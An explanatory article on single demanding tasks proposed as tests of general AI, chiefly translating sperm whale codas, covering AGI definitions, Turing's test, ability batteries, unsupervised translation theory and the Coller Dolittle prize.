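# Hard, checkable tasks proposed as tests of general AI, from understanding whales to maintaining a codebase unaided

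## What it means to test for general AI with one hard task

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers have argued for decades about how to recognise general AI, and no empirical test for it is generally accepted, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

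One way to test for general AI is to choose a single very hard task whose result anyone can see, and wait for a machine to do it. Candidates include understanding what whales communicate, keeping a large piece of software running for a year without human help, rediscovering general relativity from the physics known in 1911, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The people who set these tasks had different purposes, and some were not thinking about general AI.

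### Why definitions of general AI differ

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, but almost nobody noticed. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a group of researchers came up with it again around 2002 while looking for a book title. "Artificial intelligence" by then covered chess programs and spam filters, and they wanted a name for the field's original ambition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the phrase. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

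The word "general" therefore referred to breadth, not to any particular level of skill. That distinction has since blurred. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that general AI arrived with those models. Many other people now use the term for something that outperforms humans in all areas. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to keep breadth and skill separate by grading systems on both, but they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master before it stops being narrow.

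People who agree that general AI requires breadth still define and measure it differently. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with all human cognitive abilities. Huxiu also cites the researcher François Chollet, who looks at how efficiently a system learns, and Anthropic, which looks at how much AI speeds up research. A system that could do most paid office work but learned new skills far more slowly than a child would meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. Such disagreements resurfaced in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said that general AI had arrived.

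*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains why "human-level intelligence" does not settle what a test of general AI should measure. There is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare a machine with a human, no agreed way to add up different abilities, and no fixed budget of time and resources for the comparison. Humans also fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, arguing that cognitive abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, a test of general AI has no single quantity to measure, although the task may still be hard and worth doing.

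### Turing's test of performance

The mathematician Alan Turing faced the same difficulty with an older question, "Can machines think?" In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to answer by defining "machine" and "think" according to ordinary usage, because that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's original version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them questions and reads their typed answers. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In later versions, a judge usually has to tell a person from a machine.

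Turing's comparison is an early example of a pass criterion, the stated condition for passing a test. It is incomplete because he did not specify the number of interrogators or the length of the questioning. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, but he did not offer this as a pass mark.

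Turing's imitation game is a single task that can test a wide range of abilities, because the interrogator may ask about anything. His sample questions call for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. A win would count in the machine's favour, but a loss would leave open whether it can think, because a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and lose for that reason. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well.

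Not everyone accepts that passing such a test would show intelligence. In a comment on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revives the old counterexample of a look-up table that stores a reply to every possible input. Such a table would give all the right answers, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that it might have to be larger than the visible universe but thinks its size is irrelevant, because the example only has to show that something without intelligence can produce good output. The post discusses a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue the opposite. They say that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour without looking inside anyone's head, and that evidence accumulates even though no single test is definitive.

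In an actual test, the size of the table matters more than Maudlin allows, because nobody can cheat with a table that cannot exist. But a model that has memorised a large part of the internet does exist, and it raises a smaller version of the same worry. Perhaps this is why passing the Turing test has persuaded so few people. Deni Ellis Béchard notes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025 and that this barely made the news.

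### Measuring breadth with many small tests

The most direct way to measure breadth is to test many abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It defines general AI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. To measure this, it uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means general AI.

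| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Long documents, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
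| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The totals show fast progress, but the separate rows are more informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile that Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged". Both models are now old, and the project's site lists no scores for later ones.

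The method has limits, most of which its creators acknowledge. The total depends on the choice to use equal weights. The tests leave out physical skills, and the examples are in English. A high total can also hide a severe gap. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would behave like a person with amnesia, so the creators recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

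They also warn that a system can use a strength to cover for a weakness. A model without lasting memory can seem to remember a codebase (all the code for a piece of software) by rereading it each time it starts work. They think this stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. This is one argument for setting a task that lasts a year.

Others have also chosen batteries, meaning sets of separate tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and compare systems with people. Chojecki (2025) writes in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* that general AI is "not a single-task milestone" but a property of performance over many batteries.

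### The case for one demanding task

One reason to test for general AI with a single hard task is that exam scores can be misleading when a machine takes the exam. Language models have done well on the bar exam, but Mitchell points out that a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same score can do. Her point concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The bar exam is a fair sign of legal competence in people because those who know the material usually also have much else that a lawyer needs. A machine can have the knowledge without those other abilities. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, has the same problem when its tasks only stand in for some larger ability.

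A real task tests an ability directly instead of through a proxy. If a system has kept a company's software working for a year, nobody has to infer from a test score that it can. The work also seems to require many abilities at once, including reading unfamiliar code, planning, remembering why someone made an earlier change, and identifying the problem behind a customer's complaint.

Testing for general AI with one hard task assumes that a system with only narrow abilities couldn't do it. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much wider range of abilities, because predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. But Musser observes that people who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. A task may draw on all the abilities of one kind of mind and few of another's, and it is hard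 to know which in advance. Chess served for decades as a proxy for thinking, until a machine won by methods that few people wanted to call thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people redefine "real intelligence" after every such success to keep humans distinct, but they may also have learned that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

A second argument for these tasks is that their results would be useful. Biologists would value a translation of whale calls whatever they learned from it about the machine that produced it, and working software is useful in itself. This is a good reason to attempt the tasks, but a valuable result isn't evidence that the system behind it has general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which earns billions of dollars but isn't intelligent.

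The remaining argument for such tasks is that a model is less likely to have memorised the answers. A test of reasoning can become a test of recall if its answers, or close hints of them, appear in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues report that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use new ones. No model can have memorised a translation of whale calls that nobody has written, or next year's faults in a particular program. Other tasks are harder to protect. A model that is supposed to rediscover relativity must not have been trained on anything physicists wrote after 1911, which is difficult to guarantee.

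When a task has no existing answer that could leak, evaluators may also lack a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to grade against. Software tasks offer a good deal of ground truth, since a program either returns the right balance or does not. Whale communication offers very little, because no human can translate it, and a fluent, plausible but wrong translation could be hard to detect.

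The pass criterion also has to state whether it applies to the model alone or to the model together with its harness, the software that normally gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Harnesses can change results a great deal. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The harness would matter at least as much over a year of unattended work.

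### Tasks any general AI could do, and tasks only a general AI could do

Chess also illustrates the difference between a necessary test and a sufficient one, on which the whole approach depends. Most adults can learn the rules and play a passable game, so any general AI could do the same. Chess is therefore a necessary test, and a system that cannot learn to play it at all is not general. A sufficient test is one that only a general AI could pass. Chess does not qualify, because a chess program plays very well and can do nothing else. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places mastery of one game at the lowest degree of generality, since the skill does not carry over even to closely related tasks.

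Making a necessary test harder does not make it sufficient, and it can stop the test from being necessary. Suppose the task changes from playing a passable game of chess to beating Kasparov. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 and was not general. Almost no human could beat him, and an AI with the full range of ordinary human abilities would probably lose, so an AI could be general and still fail the test. The same could happen if the task is understanding whales. No person has managed it, so a machine could equal people in every respect and still fail.

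People who favour one spectacular task usually hope that success would be sufficient to show that a system is general, because they believe only general AI could succeed. Listing the abilities the task seems to need can't prove that belief, and a single narrow system that succeeded would disprove it. Success might still make it more likely that a system is general.

### Where the whale and codebase proposals come from

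Some people have proposed a single task as a test of general AI, and Hassabis is the clearest case. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports that he suggested giving a system only the knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity as Einstein did, and that he said "if yes, it's AGI".

There seems to be no comparable text for understanding whales or maintaining a codebase. The AGI Society names older proposals, including Turing's game, the coffee test, a Robot Student Test and an Employment Test, but neither of these two tasks. Researchers who work on the underlying problems have their own aims, so it would be wrong to credit them with proposing either task as a test of general AI.

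Understanding animals is a goal of biology and linguistics. Scientific American's *Google Is Training AI to Speak Dolphin* describes advances in AI as reviving a dream that some scientists already had. In a talk at the OpenAI Forum, the linguist Gašper Beguš presented sperm whales as a case study in interpretability, the practice of looking inside a neural network to find out what it has learned. According to OpenAI's summary, he also connected the work to law and policy.

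The codebase task comes from software engineering, where researchers have long wanted to automate programming. Their benchmarks have progressed from completing a few lines of code to fixing bugs and, more recently, to maintaining a program through months of changes.

Understanding whales and maintaining a codebase unaided both appear to have been proposed as tests of general AI in informal arguments, where someone names the feat that would convince them. People who pose such challenges rarely define what counts as passing. "Understand what whales say" might mean predicting the next click in a sequence, linking a call to what the animals do afterwards, or holding a conversation, and these differ enormously in difficulty.

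## Understanding whales and dolphins: what is known and what translation would require

Much of the recent work on whale communication comes from Project CETI (the Cetacean Translation Initiative), a nonprofit that studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. The marine biologist David Gruber founded it, and its team includes linguists, cryptographers and roboticists. The group wants to listen to the whales and translate what they communicate (Project CETI, *Sperm Whale Phonetic Alphabet Proposed for the First Time*, 2024). It also hopes the results will win whales more legal protection (Kemeny, *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, 2026). Neither source presents translation as a test of general AI.

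### How a sperm whale builds a coda

A sperm whale clicks by forcing air through a pair of lips inside its nose. It uses some clicks as sonar and others in codas, which are short patterned series that generally last less than two seconds. The whales exchange codas while they socialise and between deep dives for food, sometimes taking turns and sometimes overlapping.

Biologists have long sorted sperm whale codas by the number of clicks and the gaps between them. In the common "1+1+3" coda, two slow clicks come before three quick ones. This method yields about 150 types worldwide and 21 in the eastern Caribbean. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024) thought 21 fixed signals were few for animals that make decisions as groups, learn from one another and live in clans with separate cultures.

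Sharma and colleagues went back to 8,719 codas that the Dominica Sperm Whale Project had recorded between 2005 and 2018, from at least 60 whales of one clan. They plotted whole conversations instead of examining each coda alone, with one axis for the time since the conversation began and the other for the time since the coda began. The plots showed that the old types lumped together features that vary separately. The researchers gave these features names from music.

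| Feature | What varies | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | The relative spacing of the clicks, whatever the coda's total length | 18 |
| Tempo | The total length, which clusters around a few durations | 5 |
| Rubato | Gradual change in length from one coda to the next | 3 (longer, shorter, steady) |
| Ornamentation | An extra click at the end | 2 (present, absent) |

The team tested whether rubato was just sloppiness. Successive codas from the same whale differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, against 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type. Whales also matched each other's coda lengths. Overlapping codas from two whales differed by 0.099 seconds, against 0.129 seconds for pairs of the same type that did not overlap. These differences are small, but chance would very rarely produce them.

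Ornaments appear in only 4 per cent of codas. They are more common at the start or end of a whale's series of calls, and the other whale is more likely to join in, pause or fall silent after one. This is some evidence that other whales notice them.

Multiplying the values in the table gives 540 possible codas, but the whales do not use them all. Sharma and colleagues count at least 143 combinations that occur frequently, though 156 is a widely repeated figure. Either number is several times the earlier count of 21. The features combine less freely than the multiplication suggests, since only 22 per cent of the combinations of rhythm and tempo can appear both with and without rubato and ornaments. The researchers studied only the structure of codas and did not investigate what any coda means or play calls back to whales to see how they would react.

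### Patterns inside the clicks

All these features concern the timing of the clicks. Another line of work, which began with a neural network, studies how the clicks sound. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) start from the problem that nobody knows which properties of a coda could carry meaning. They reason that a model forced to imitate codas while encoding a message in them would tie the message to the properties that matter most.

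Their model is a generative adversarial network. One neural network, the generator, produces sounds, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real recordings, which pushes the generator towards better imitations. In this version the generator receives 95 random numbers and a five-bit code. A third network learns to recover the code from the sound alone, and the generator is penalised when that network fails. The team trained the system on 2,209 recordings of the five most common coda types.

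To find out what each bit controlled, they then raised one bit far above the values used in training, to as much as 12.5, while holding the others at zero, and measured the resulting codas. They repeated this with 2,500 different sets of random numbers. One bit governed the number of clicks, and raising it also made the clicks closer together and more regular. Another mainly changed the average frequency of the clicks, and a third changed how much the frequency varied within a coda.

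Biologists already classified codas by the number and spacing of clicks, so the model had independently found features they already considered important, but the two frequency properties were new. The model also made longer codas more regular, as real whales do, although its training recordings contained no coda with more than five clicks.

Beguš and colleagues stress that the causal claim holds only within the model. Increasing a bit's value changes the synthetic codas, but this doesn't prove that whales use the same property. The method also finds only properties that researchers think to measure. And a network trained to imitate recordings will reproduce whatever the ocean or the microphone adds to them.

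The team had these results well before the paper appeared in August 2026, and then looked for the frequency properties in real codas. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) used recordings from tags attached to whales with suction cups. They applied a standard method for analysing human vowels to 1,214 codas from the tagged whales. The method looks for formants, the frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat amplifies.

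They found two kinds of coda. One, which they called the *a*-vowel, has a single formant below 10 kilohertz, at about 5,800 hertz. The other, the *i*-vowel, has two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 hertz. The letters are only labels. To a human ear, the sounds are hard to tell apart until someone removes the silences between clicks. Some codas also glide up or down in frequency, like the diphthong in "cow".

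In 78 per cent of codas, every click was the same vowel, either *a* or *i*. If each click in a five-click coda were independently *a* or *i*, in roughly the proportions the team observed, only about 12 per cent of codas would be so uniform, so independent noise is a poor explanation. Anything that changes slowly, such as the whale's depth, could still produce uniform codas, and depth did correlate with frequency (r = 0.59). The team replies that whales produce both vowels at many depths, and that a whale called Pinchy switched from one to the other between consecutive codas.

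*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vowels also behave like human ones. The *a*-codas are generally longer, the *i*-codas come in short and long versions, and the mix of vowels depends on the coda's rhythm. When the first or last click of a coda doesn't match the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda. Adjacent sounds in human speech can blend in a similar way.

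Independent analysts have had to work with few recordings. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026), an analysis of 1,132 codas, reports predicting a coda's overall acoustic form with 14.3 per cent accuracy from timing, 10.3 per cent from the sounds of the clicks, and 25.8 per cent from both together. But the codas came from four sources, and a test across those sources gave p = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the test was two-sided, 0.125 is the lowest value four sources could have given, however strong the effect.

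### Why biologists and linguists are sceptical

Luke Rendell, who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense" in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. A sperm whale's click is several pulses in quick succession, and he thinks these pulses can create ripples in a recording that look like formants. Beguš says his team was careful and found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, though it had not yet published that work.

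A blog post by a non-specialist, *how articulate are the whales*, offers a related explanation. Its writer set out to show that the two vowels depended on arbitrary settings in the analysis, but found that they survived most changes of settings. The post still argues that the second formant is interference between sound that leaves the whale's head directly and sound that first bounces off an air sac. A click lasts about five milliseconds, too short for any muscle to reshape it. Commenters objected that a whale could set the shape of its air sac before a coda and leave it there. The writer answered that some codas switch vowel partway through, within about 100 milliseconds, which would require control as fast as human speech.

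Interference and deliberate control are compatible, since Beguš and his colleagues themselves suggest that the air sac shapes the sound. It is harder to tell whether the whales intend the difference or listen for it. Stephanie King, a marine biologist at the University of Bristol, suspects that the pattern reflects arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed the animal is. This would also explain why the vowels go with particular rhythms, because an excited whale might change both at once. Shane Gero of Project CETI agrees that the pattern might encode an emotional state. Rendell sees no evidence that other whales respond to it.

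Denise Herzing, who has studied dolphins for more than 40 years, thinks the finding is worth exploring but objects to the word "vowel" because readers may conclude that whales have something like human language. She told Science News that unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s stopped communication research in her field for a long time. The word "alphabet" drew similar complaints. Gene Buckley, commenting on Language Log's *A new look at sperm whale communication* (2024), pointed out that an alphabet is a feature of writing.

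The two sides disagree less about meaning than their argument suggests. Biologists have good evidence that codas signal a whale's clan, but nobody has shown that a coda refers to anything, such as a squid or a place. Beguš and colleagues say so in the vowel paper. In April 2026, Beguš again said of the vowels, in Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, "We don't know for certain whether they carry meaning".

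### What audio models can do with animal calls

Several groups have trained larger models on animal sounds, and the training data largely determines what each model can do. NatureLM-audio was trained on recordings of animal sounds, speech and music, paired with text. It connects an audio encoder to Meta's language model Llama 3.1, so users can ask questions about a recording in English. *NatureLM-audio* (2024) reports that it can classify species absent from its training data. A version from October 2026 accepts longer recordings and several files at once, according to *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026). Users can also ask such a model about the context of a call, but it was trained on labels that people had already written, so it applies biologists' existing knowledge to new recordings, perhaps a million of them. Nobody has written text explaining what a coda means, so the model has none to learn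 from.

Google announced DolphinGemma, a model that works without captions, in April 2025 with researchers at Georgia Tech and the Wild Dolphin Project, which Herzing founded. The model has about 400 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers trained it on the project's recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins, after converting the sound into a sequence of discrete units. Given a stretch of dolphin sound, it predicts what comes next, as a language model does with text, so it can also generate new dolphin-like sounds.

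Other models sort calls by how they sound. *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment* (2026) describes adapting Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to dolphins. The model trains on sets of three sounds, two of the same type and one of another, and learns to place the matching pair close together. It also learns to separate whistles, burst pulses and sonar clicks from noise. Researchers can then line up many sequences and look for shared stretches, as biologists do with DNA.

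WhAM generates synthetic sperm whale codas that expert listeners judged similar to real ones. *WhAM* (2025) also reports that the model's internal representations help to classify codas by rhythm, vowel and social unit. The word "translative" in the paper's subtitle refers only to acoustic translation, in which the model gives another sound the character of a coda. However, Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Music of the Deep*, found measurable differences between WhAM's codas and matched natural ones.

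### Why predicting a call is not understanding it

A model can predict, classify and generate calls without any information about what they mean. Suppose someone replaced every word in a library with a number, always using the same number for the same word. A model trained on the numbers could predict the next number as well as another model predicts the next word, and labelling 512 as "shark" or "salmon" would not change its predictions. The sequences show only how the symbols relate to one another, so the meanings have to come from other evidence.

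A model's predictions of whale calls could improve for reasons unrelated to any message. Whales match each other's tempo when their codas overlap, so a model can predict the length of the next coda from the last one without explaining why whales do this. Clans favour different codas, so a model can also gain accuracy by identifying which clan is calling. Sinha and Chavan found that knowing the last two codas predicts the next one better than knowing only the last. This shows that codas have structure over longer stretches, but so do melodies, which need not refer to anything.

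A model trained to predict can still pick up facts about the world. The language model GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". A good enough model of whale calls might contain similar facts about whale life. To read those facts, researchers would have to connect the calls to something else. They could use the whales' behaviour and test the connection with playback experiments. In theory, they could also use what people already know about the world.

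### Translating without a dictionary

Computers usually learn to translate by training on texts that exist in both languages. Some systems have learned to translate between languages such as English and French without paired texts, by matching the overall statistics of the two languages. This works because English and French speakers write about much the same things. That assumption fails for whales, which do not communicate about many of the things people write about, such as smartphones.

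Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask what could take its place. Three of the four authors are computer scientists and the fourth is Gruber. They first define a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both whale and English, would give. A system's error rate is the share of whale messages that it translates differently from her. Where English has no words for something, she might say only "something about echolocation".

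The theory then assumes three things. First, the mermaid's translator belongs to a known set of candidates. Second, each candidate gives different whale messages different translations, so no information is lost. Third, there is a "prior", a score for how plausible any English text would be as a translation from whale. In practice, the score might come from a language model trained on a great deal of text about whales and the sea. The prior must never rule out a true translation, but it doesn't have to predict what whales say.

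The method runs every recorded message through every candidate translator and chooses the one whose translations are most plausible taken together. In the paper's example, a whale has just returned from a reef and reports many sea turtles there. A translator that consistently turned "reef" into "ocean basin" would produce a grammatical story, but turtles do not live at the bottom of an ocean basin, and GPT-3 rated that story about a thousand times less likely than the reef version. One such mistake might go unnoticed, but over thousands of messages a wrong translator should produce more and more oddities.

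To find out when this works, the authors analyse two simplified languages. In one of them, every message states a relation between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". Together, the messages form a network in which things are points and facts are arrows. A Welsh example shows how the pattern of facts can reveal what words mean. A reader who knows no Welsh sees *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and knows that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring. Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, so it must mean "shark". *Eog* is then "salmon", and *bennog* is "herring".

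For this language they prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the error rate is no more than a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here m is the number of recorded messages, r is the number of things the whales talk about, n is the number of things in the English network, and d is the average number of facts about each thing. α is the agreement between the two networks, which is 1 if they match wherever they overlap and close to 0 if they are almost unrelated.

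More recordings shrink only the part that contains m, and halving that part takes four times as many recordings. A larger vocabulary needs proportionately more recordings. The part with d does not shrink with more recordings, because it measures real ambiguity. If two animals eat the same prey and have the same predators, no amount of text will show which is which. More facts about each animal will separate them, so a richer language is easier to translate. Halving the agreement, α, means that d must be four times as large to keep this part the same.

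The other simplified language has no internal structure at all. Whale and English share only a certain amount of nonsense, things that neither would say because the world does not work that way, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Here α is the fraction of texts that both exclude. If |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |T| the number of different texts in the whale language, the error rate is at most a constant times

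log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

The logarithm of |Θ| is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one translator from the candidates. More complicated translators need more recordings. If the whale language is small, |T| limits the accuracy and further recording does not help. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound, showing that for some sets of candidates no algorithm can do much better.

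In both results, the amount of data needed is similar to that for ordinary learning from labelled examples, which is encouraging. Simulations agreed with the theorems, but they used invented languages and networks of at most ten points. The proofs show that the recordings contain enough information to identify a good translator, but not that a computer could find it in a reasonable time. They also assume that somebody has already divided the sound into the right units, and the disputes over ornaments and vowels show that this is unsettled. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as a first step and say that neither model is meant to describe natural language accurately.

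### How much the recordings contain

The existing data falls far short, as a rough calculation shows. With 156 types of coda, a label can carry at most log₂ 156, or about 7.3 bits, so nine thousand labels carry at most 66,000 bits. That is about 8 kilobytes, the size of a plain English text of about 1,400 words.

Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes that whales use every coda type equally often. In the older classification of about 22 types, the two most common make up 65 per cent of all recorded codas. That imbalance alone reduces the maximum information a label can carry from 4.5 bits to 3.1.

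The labels omit exact timing, who is calling, who answers, and what the whales are doing. Marking each coda as *a* or *i* would add at most one bit per coda, or about a kilobyte in total. The audio is far larger, since two seconds from one of the whale tags takes up nearly a megabyte. Much of that is noise and detail that may not matter to a whale, and nobody knows which parts matter. Context is probably more valuable than extra acoustic detail, because it could connect a call to an event. Project CETI is now collecting data on where the whales are and what they are doing when they make different codas.

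Language models learn from far more data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model inside NatureLM-audio, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, more than seven billion times the size of the coda labels.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the whale project, because a translator has less to learn than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues note that it does not need to know that calves nurse from their mothers, since the English model in their scheme supplies such knowledge. But their theorem for the unstructured language can be applied directly to the whale data. The calculation here assumes the most favourable value of α, one half, and a whale language large enough not to limit the result. It counts each of the 9,000 codas as a complete message and accepts errors on 10 per cent of them. Under these assumptions, the theorem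 guarantees success with 99 per cent confidence only if about 99 bits are enough to pick out the right translator.

That is very little. Even a bare dictionary that pairs 156 codas with 156 meanings, where the meanings are already known and only the pairing is missing, takes about 916 bits to specify. Under the same theorem, it would require about 77,000 messages. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem's constants are loose and a real language would have structure that helps. Still, a translator that handled context and grammar would need a much longer description than a dictionary.

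This affects what the task can test, because if the recordings do not contain enough information to identify the right translation, greater intelligence alone will not be enough to find it. The system would need new evidence from more recordings, observation or experiments with the whales.

### Whether there is a language to translate

People combine meaningless sounds into words, and words into an unlimited number of sentences. Linguists call this central feature of human language "duality of patterning". Sharma and colleagues think sperm whales might be the first other species found to do this. The combinations they found in the whales' codas are necessary for duality of patterning, but they are also consistent with much simpler systems, in which a coda's features indicate the caller's clan and perhaps its mood.

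If whale communication is that simple, the mermaid would have little to do. She might translate most codas as "I am one of your clan". One commenter on the blog post makes a similar suggestion, that whales may just be saying "I am large and over here". An AI system that reported this would be right, but few people would accept it as the feat they had in mind. The translation would also be hard to confirm, because a system that had missed everything subtle could produce the same one.

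Choosing the most plausible translator does not show that its translations are correct, because the method would return the best-scoring English translations even if the clicks were random. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a related puzzle, in which two beings converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

A more modest goal avoids part of the problem. Beguš hopes that by 2031 his team will understand and be able to use about 20 whale expressions, such as ones related to diving and sleep, according to a Gizmodo article reposted by SoylentNews. Gruber told Kemeny that the project can already begin to predict simple behaviour such as diving from the whales' voices. A reliable link between a call and a dive requires no grammar, and whales could have 20 such calls without having a language, so finding them would be a much weaker sign of general AI than translating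 a conversation.

Translating a sperm whale conversation may be impossible, because sperm whales may have no language in the human sense. In that case every system would fail, even one that surpasses people at everything else, and we would learn nothing about its intelligence from its failure.

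## Conversing with an animal: the Coller Dolittle prize and how success would be judged

A translation of whale calls would be more convincing if a whale responded to it as expected. The Coller Dolittle Challenge asks for this kind of evidence and accepts work on any species. The British entrepreneur Jeremy Coller funds it through his foundation, which runs it with Tel Aviv University. The organisers want to understand animals and improve how people treat them, and they do not call the challenge a test of general AI.

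### What the prize requires

An annual prize of US$100,000 rewards research that a team has already carried out. The Jeremy Coller Foundation sets three criteria:

- The researchers communicate with the animal, or decipher its communication, by non-invasive means.
- They demonstrate communication in more than one context, such as alarm, mating or foraging, with the animal's own signals. The judges prefer an interactive and autonomous system.
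- The animal responds measurably to the signals that the researchers broadcast.

There is also a grand prize, which nobody has won, of either a US$10 million equity investment or US$500,000 in cash. According to the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Researchers Awarded $100,000 for Identifying First Evidence of Possible Language-like Communication* (2025), a team wins it when the animal "communicates independently without recognizing that it is communicating with humans". The published terms don't give a minimum length for the exchange or explain how the judges would determine what the animal recognises.

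The condition about recognition comes from Turing's imitation game, with an animal as the interrogator. Yossi Yovel, a zoologist who chairs the judges, had proposed something similar with the geneticist Oded Rechavi in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023).

### Yovel and Rechavi's doubts about talking to animals

Yovel studies bats and Rechavi studies worms. In Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*, Yovel recalls Rechavi asking whether giving a worm a scent signal and seeing it react counted as talking to it. Yovel thought the case was borderline because the communication concerned only one context.

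Their paper sets three conditions for success, which ScienceAlert summarises. The machine has to use the animal's own signals, so a dog obeying commands does not count. It has to use them in several contexts, and the animal has to respond as it would to a member of its own species. A robot honeybee already meets the first and third conditions. It performs the waggle dance, which bees use to tell each other where food is, and real bees have followed its directions. It doesn't meet the second because it can't communicate about anything else.

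One of the three obstacles Yovel and Rechavi see to going further is that a model can produce a realistic call without anyone knowing when an animal would use it. Yovel's group generated a bat call that no bat had ever made, and it may be gibberish. The group also labelled fruit bat calls by what the bats seemed to be doing and trained a model to recognise those contexts from the sound. But Yovel points out in Nautilus' *AI Could Help Humans Understand Animals* (2025) that the labels covered only contexts people could name, such as feeding and sleeping, and bats may have others.

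An algorithm could look for contexts without human labels, but it might find spurious patterns. Researchers would then have to test those patterns on animals, which is the second obstacle because an animal's response can be ambiguous. If a bat moves an ear when it hears a synthetic call, it may have understood a greeting or merely noticed a sound.

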